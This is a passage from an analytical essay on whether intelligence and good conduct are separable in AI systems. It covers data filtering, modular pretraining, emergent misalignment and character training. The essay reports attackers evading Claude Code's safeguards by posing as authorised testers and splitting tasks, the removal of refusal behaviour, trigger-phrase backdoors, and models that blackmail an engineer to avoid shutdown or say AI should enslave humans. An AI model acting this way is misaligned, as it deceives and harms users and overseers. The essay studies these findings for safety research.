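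Dung replies that even if moral and other reasoning develop together, moral understanding need not bring moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics without wanting to act on their conclusions. The students' skill at judging whom to trust would be just as useful to a swindler looking for trusting victims.

People revise their goals after moral reflection, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. The first is that human final goals are really basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise either. This is hard to accept, since hunger strikers give up food for the sake of something else. The second is that reasoning may influence goals in people but not in AI systems, whose goals come from training. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system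 will become skilled at getting that reward whether or not it makes sense as a goal.

Dung assumes that the reward determines what the system ultimately pursues. That is too simple for some language models, which may pick up habits from reward training without pursuing the reward itself. He also leaves open whether developers could use any reward they liked to train a system to do a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. This matters because if some abilities can be learned only by a system with certain goals, intelligence and goals are not fully independent.

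Railton's work suggests some candidates. Broad learning may well require curiosity and a readiness to trust one's own senses, but a criminal can have both. Cooperation is a better candidate, because people learn so much from one another, and a language would be useless if most of its speakers lied. Railton acknowledges that a single liar can do well among honest people, but answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. In his example, self-driving cars would learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own for strategic advantage. However, machines could meet this requirement by cooperating with one another, without caring about people.

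### Values as a guide to what matters

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a different reason to think that intelligence needs values. Like the defenders of massive modularity, he starts from the fact that no thinker could examine every possibility, but he argues that thinkers use values to decide what to ignore. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before being harmed, so the taste is both a prediction and an evaluation. He calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden" because knowledge and values evolved together in this way.

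He thinks the orthogonality thesis also fails for language models, because they learn human authors' values along with their knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost never produce "OK", since people rarely write that. In his view, the values in the text help the model find a sensible continuation among an astronomical number of possible ones.

The argument from the number of possibilities shows that a thinker needs some values, but not that it needs good ones. AlphaZero ignores most lines of play by using a learned estimate of how likely each position is to lead to a win, and winning is the only thing it values. A burglar looking at a house also notices what is relevant to burgling it.

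Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, because their training does give them a lot of information about human values. But human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and trial transcripts, and a model that predicts text well must be able to predict what a murderer would say. Heylighen also wants developers to train models to refuse requests from criminals, which would hardly be necessary if the values a model learned from its training text always determined its behaviour.

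### Intelligence and conduct in people

If intelligence tended to correct bad goals, more intelligent people should on average care more about others. One test of this is psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and skill at manipulating people. Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for it in 1941, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, later research has not supported this view.

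Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) combined the results of many studies in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*. The correlations between intelligence and these problems were all small.

| Trait or disorder | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 |
| Antisocial personality disorder (persistent disregard for others' rights) | −0.13 |
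| Conduct disorder (serious misbehaviour in young people) | −0.11 |
| Oppositional defiant disorder (persistent defiance in children) | +0.06 |

A correlation of −0.07 is tiny. If both traits followed a bell curve, about 48 per cent of people with above-average intelligence would also be above average in psychopathy, compared with 52 per cent of people with below-average intelligence. Intelligence would account for about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy and less than two per cent in antisocial personality disorder.

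The overall figure also combines traits that relate to intelligence differently. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the interpersonal side of psychopathy, which includes charm and manipulation, was associated with slightly higher intelligence, while the emotional side, which includes callousness, was associated with slightly lower intelligence. Both the general view and the bundle view are compatible with this finding. Manipulating people takes skill, and callousness may slightly impair intellectual ability.

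Railton cites psychopaths as suggestive evidence for his view, because they tend to be poor at controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, a small study of offenders, gives this mixed support. Offenders with more antisocial traits made riskier choices in a gambling game (the correlation between those traits and game scores was −0.35). But callousness had no significant relationship with the scores, so indifference to others did not by itself seem to make people worse at deciding.

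Crime has a clearer link with intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite many studies in which people with lower scores were more likely to offend, and a meta-analysis in which higher intelligence seemed to protect against offending. This link could exist even if intelligent people's goals are no better, since they may have more to lose from prison, better ways to earn money and a better chance of not getting caught.

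The human evidence is therefore mildly encouraging at best, and it may not apply to machines. Almost everyone starts life with much the same drives and grows up depending on other people. We can learn little about minds that began with different goals from a weak correlation between intelligence and good conduct among people who are so alike.

### If the mind is a bundle

Müller and Cannon rely on the general view when they move from power supplies to ethics. If a single capacity lets a machine think outside any frame, a machine that can consider things beyond a chess game, such as its power supply, should also be able to question the value of chess. On the bundle view, these abilities could be separate tools, and a machine might have only the first. Häggström excludes such a machine by defining superintelligence as superiority in nearly everything. But a machine that surpassed people at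 engineering, hacking and persuasion, and was hopeless at ethics, could escape control without meeting his definition. The bundle view therefore makes it easier to describe the kind of machine that Müller and Cannon doubt could exist.

Railton's argument depends even more on the general view, because it requires moral learning and other learning to share mechanisms. If the mechanisms are separate, a fault in one could leave the other intact, much as R.M. lost much of his ability to reason about social contracts but not about precautions. Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation is compatible with either view.

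A mind that wants paperclips can judge a new goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips, whether its intelligence is one general capacity or a bundle of specialised tools. But the bundle view gives a reason to doubt that the old goal will stay fixed. If goals compete for control, like Builder and Wrecker in Minsky's account of a child at play, the balance can shift as one part grows stronger, without the mind ever deciding whether to change its goal. This shift could make the mind crueller as easily as kinder.

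Heylighen combines the two pictures. He describes an organism's values as many partly independent mechanisms that never add up to a single score, but he does not think they can be separated from what the organism knows. An AI system built like this would have no single goal that its developers, or anyone else, could replace to redirect everything it does.

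## Whether dangerous skills and good conduct can be separated from the rest

How easily people could turn an AI system to harmful ends depends partly on how its abilities are connected. If hacking is a separate skill, developers can leave it out, but if good conduct is separate from skill, someone can remove it and keep a capable system. People have found reasons for hope and worry both in the view that intelligence is one general capacity and in the view that it is a bundle of specialised tools.

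### Many bounded services

The hopeful argument from the bundle view is that because someone has to build each tool, AI will acquire dangerous skills one at a time and people will see them coming. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He wrote that one small system is unlikely to improve itself suddenly and take over the world, because progress mostly comes from many small improvements, not a few enormous ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late to act.

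The engineer Eric Drexler made a related argument about tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own, and expected a growing collection of "services" instead. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within limits on what it produces, what resources it uses and how long it takes. A program that translates a document and then stops is a service, even if it translates extremely well.

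*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides, argues that AI can automate more and more of research and development, including the work of making new AI systems, because that work is a collection of tasks. Eventually this automated development could supply a service for any task people want done. The general intelligence would then lie in the ability to develop new services, and no single service would need it.

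Separate services would be safer if a harmful project needed several skills and one was missing. Suppose an attack on a dam's control system has four steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success. The whole attack then has a 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, chance of success. If the attacker's chance at one step is only 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7 per cent.

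But the attacker may be able to get the missing skill from another service or from a person. A bounded task can also require broad knowledge. Sotala points out that superintelligent translation would require a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science, and much of that would be useful for other purposes.

A further objection is that people will want to combine services into agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Someone who wants to make money would rather give one system that goal than direct a hundred services. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen added that agents should learn faster, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Drexler's account allows for agents. *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him describing them as "a class of service-providing products", which he does not consider necessary for progress.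 This is a reasonable answer to the claim that advanced AI has to be an agent, but it gives little protection if customers prefer agents. AI companies now sell language models that plan and carry out long jobs with software tools.

Hanson argued that progress would be gradual and that it would come one subject at a time. He was largely right about the first. The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, describes progress as "extremely smooth" and thinks this gives developers time to learn from their mistakes. But progress can be gradual without coming one subject at a time, and language models' scores on very different tests have risen together. Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which is now hard to believe.

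### Tools that cannot judge their users

The bundle view also gives a reason for worry, because a specialised tool may have no part that judges how it is being used. A service that finds flaws in software works as well for a thief as for the software's owner. Pinker's "contraption of gadgets" could likewise include a very good gadget for chemistry but none for judging why someone wants a chemical.

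In 2025 attackers exploited something like this in a language model. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) describes a spying campaign against about 30 companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said the attackers used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. They got past its safety training by pretending to be security professionals with permission to test the systems and, according to Anthropic, by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Claude Code had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but the attackers used it like a set of bounded services, each with too little information to reveal the attack's purpose.

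The best reply is that the judgement can come from outside the tool, as when a pharmacist checks a prescription before handing over pills. Similarly, a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can watch for misuse, and Anthropic did eventually detect the campaign this way. This works only while someone controls access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the network's adjustable numbers, run the model privately and train it further, so its makers can't check who is using it or why.

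### What comes with a general capacity

If intelligence is one general capacity, skill at harmless tasks may carry over to dangerous ones. A system that can understand an unfamiliar program and find the error in it has much of what it needs to break into that program. The spies used Claude Code, a product for ordinary programmers, and did not have to build a separate hacking tool.

One reply is that the skill also helps defenders. Anthropic gave this reason for continuing to develop such models, and it is a good one where defenders can act quickly. Another is that even a general capacity needs information. A brilliant reasoner who has never read any virology will be a poor virologist for some time, so developers might limit the danger by controlling what a model learns.

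The general view also offers some hope, because good judgement might come with general intelligence. Railton's account of children gave one reason to expect this. Language models give another, since Garriga-Alonso says that after training on human text, a model "understands human values fairly innately". If the same training produces both the model's skill and its decency, it might be hard to get one without the other. Dung left open the similar possibility that some abilities can be learned only by a system with certain goals.

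A model can understand values without acting on them, as o3's cheating showed. People can also remove at least one kind of good conduct, the refusal of harmful requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity in each one controlled whether it refused a request. When they erased this pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities. Refusing is only a small part of good judgement, though, and deeper forms of good judgement might be harder to remove.

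These arguments lead to different predictions about what will happen when developers change one part of a model's training. If skills are separate, leaving out the material on hacking should produce a model that programs well but hacks badly. If skills come mostly from a general capacity, the model should learn to hack anyway. Similarly, if conduct consists of separate habits, teaching a model to misbehave in one subject should not affect how it behaves in others.

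### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove a dangerous skill, hacking, from a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that material on hacking had got into the text for "mid-training", the stage after the main pretraining, and into the tasks for training with reward. Moonshot removed the material from both but kept the training in general programming.

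The company then compared the released model with a similar version without these restrictions, using a test that required each to find and exploit software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unrestricted version scored 90.5 per cent and the released one 81.0 per cent.

This drop doubled the share of failures, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. When a model is close to full marks, losing a few points can mean it can no longer solve many of the hardest problems. But a model that succeeds four times out of five is still a very capable hacker. In the dam example, reducing one step's chance of success from 90.5 to 81 per cent would make the whole attack only about a tenth less likely to succeed.

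The previous model scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The unrestricted version gained 57.5 points over that, and the restricted one gained 48, so removing the hacking material left more than four-fifths of the improvement intact. The removal may have missed some of that material, but the most likely explanation is that most of the gain came from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general.

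Kimi K3.1 Pro remained excellent at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming work. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. These scores show that removing the hacking material did no drastic damage to general skill, but not whether it did slight damage, because they don't include the unrestricted version.

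Moonshot also made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an existing model, Kimi K3, much more training, so the new model could have kept whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. A fairer test of separability would leave hacking material out of the training data from the start.

### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose makers filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. The researchers tested the models for "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that someone working on a biological weapon would need but that are not instructions for making one. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to complete a statement, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

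The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training of the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about biological threats. But the models could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason about them, as one would expect if a general capacity draws on a separate store of knowledge.

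Protein models show a similar pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites the case of ESM3-open, whose makers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. It became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse with other proteins.

With filtering, a company that wants one model for vetted virologists and another for everyone else has to train both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a way to get several models from a single training run. For each sensitive subject, they added a small group of neurons to every layer of a network. When the network is trained on virology text, it uses both its general neurons and its virology neurons to predict the next word, but the training procedure mostly adjusts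 the virology neurons. Deleting those neurons afterwards removes most of what the network learned about virology. Roland and colleagues thus built modules like those the bundle view describes, but they had to design the training specially to get them.

The researchers tested the method on networks with 800 million adjustable numbers and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting the group for a subject worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary network. The removal also held up well when the researchers acted as attackers and retrained the network on the missing subject. A rival method, which tries to make a finished network forget, did much worse on this test. The network soon recovered nearly all the knowledge, so the method had probably suppressed it without removing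 it.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion adjustable numbers. The larger the network, the further it fell behind an ordinary network of the same size when it lost its virology neurons. They measured the gap by how much of the ordinary network's training was needed to match the altered network's performance, so a score of 0.5 means the altered network does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. By that measure, removal works better in larger networks. But larger networks were still better at virology than smaller ones that had also lost those neurons, because general ability made up for part of the loss. Removing the neurons from a very large network might therefore reduce its skill in virology and still leave it with too much.

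A reader on the forum LessWrong asked, in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, whether the method, called GRAM, would still help if models kept learning after their release. A sufficiently capable model might then work out the missing knowledge for itself. It could rediscover a mathematical method by thinking, but finding out how a particular virus behaves would take experiments. The networks used to test GRAM were also far smaller than the leading models and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, is not sure that it will ever use GRAM in its products.

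Filtering therefore worked much better in the biology experiments than it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages. The tests also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models knew certain facts, and Roland and colleagues tested how well networks predicted text, while Moonshot's model had to break into software. Roland and colleagues successfully removed cybersecurity, among other subjects, but a model that is bad at predicting an article about hacking may still be able to hack. A model that programs well can examine a program, try something, see what happens and try again. Most of the skill of hacking may consist of such abilities, and removing them would make the model worse at ordinary work.

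### From insecure code to general malice

A bad habit that a model learns in one subject may spread to others, which would be surprising if good conduct were a bundle of separate habits. Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone who felt bored might try.

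On eight questions the researchers had selected, the model gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, although nothing in the training examples mentioned enslaving anyone. Others recommended harmful activities to a bored user. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, so most answers were still normal. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

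Two control experiments help to explain the result. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so extra training on programming was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. That code had the same flaws, but supplying it was helpful instead of treacherous. Something about the assistant's attitude to the user, which the code itself did not contain, apparently spread to other subjects.

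A third experiment showed that bad conduct can also be limited to certain prompts. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The model then gave malicious answers on many subjects when the phrase was present, but almost none when it was absent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. It reports a shared dimension in the model's internal activity that governs good conduct in general, and argues that training on insecure code pushes the model the wrong way along it. Anthropic proposes instead that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training selects and refines one of them to be the assistant. An assistant that secretly gives users flawed code is more likely to be a malicious character than a kind one, so training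 on such code makes the model more likely to act maliciously in other tasks too. This account fits the security class case better than erosion does, because a helpful teacher might write the same code.

Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found evidence for something like a character. They identified patterns in a model's internal activity that resembled a "toxic persona" and grew stronger when the model turned malicious. Strengthening the most important of these patterns made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore good conduct. The two explanations overlap, since a dimension that governs conduct in general could separate good characters from bad ones. Under either explanation, a model's behaviour in very different subjects depends partly on one shared mechanism.

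This is a kind of generality, but it only weakly supports the idea that good judgement comes with intelligence. The misaligned model could still program and hold a conversation, so its conduct had changed much more than its skill.

### When good conduct carries over

A shared mechanism for conduct should also help developers, because good behaviour in one subject could spread to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that this spread depends on what the training teaches. They were trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads in a company's email that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could try to save itself by blackmailing him. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

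The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after this and other kinds of training, averaged over the three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
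| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about its values | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. The advice worked as well as the best of the other methods with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the assistant in the advice examples was only talking to someone about that person's problem. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

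Kutasov and colleagues also audited the models for many other kinds of misconduct. The model that had learned from giving advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

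The effects of training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably also carried over, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. The benefits of such training lasted through a later stage of training with reward. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right works better than just demonstrating it. Their results support this, but the explanations also gave the model a fuller picture of the assistant's character, so the reasons themselves may not have made the difference.

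In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct depended partly on which role it played, much as the bad conduct in Betley's third experiment depended on a phrase.

Success of this kind may be the exception. Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they tested only a limited number of situations. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a central research question is how far measured good behaviour generalises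 to unfamiliar situations.

More varied training may improve good conduct, but it may also strengthen unwanted traits. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to their safety training, the model's behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reward training. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more variety favours strategies that work across many tasks. These might include both honesty and working out what the grader will reward.

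Developers seem able to change a model's conduct without much effect on its skill. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports on an Anthropic system that automatically devised training against ten kinds of misconduct. The models improved on the test for each kind without losing general ability, just as the malicious model could still program. Each improvement was measured on a test for that one fault, so the result gives little evidence of whether the improvements would spread.

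### Degrees of separation

The experiments suggest that separability is a matter of degree and works differently for skills and for conduct. Developers can remove facts about a specialised subject fairly cleanly if they act early enough. Hacking is much harder to remove, probably because it relies on many of the abilities that make a model useful. Both can be true of one system, since systems with the same general abilities may still differ in their specialised knowledge.

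Conduct divides differently from skills. Conduct learned in programming can spread to politics, even though the two require different skills, and a phrase or name in the prompt can then change it. So developers can't assume that a model that behaves well in conversation will also behave well when it controls software, and a fault in one narrow task may be a sign of faults in many others. Developers also can't rely on a model's intelligence to protect its good conduct, since people have damaged models' conduct without damaging their abilities to a comparable degree.

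It is still unknown whether developers could remove a skill like hacking by intervening earlier in training. To find out, someone would have to filter hacking material out of all of a leading model's training data, then compare that model with an unfiltered one on actual break-ins and ordinary programming. If the filtered model programmed equally well but could hardly hack, Drexler's hope of useful systems with bounded abilities would look much more realistic.
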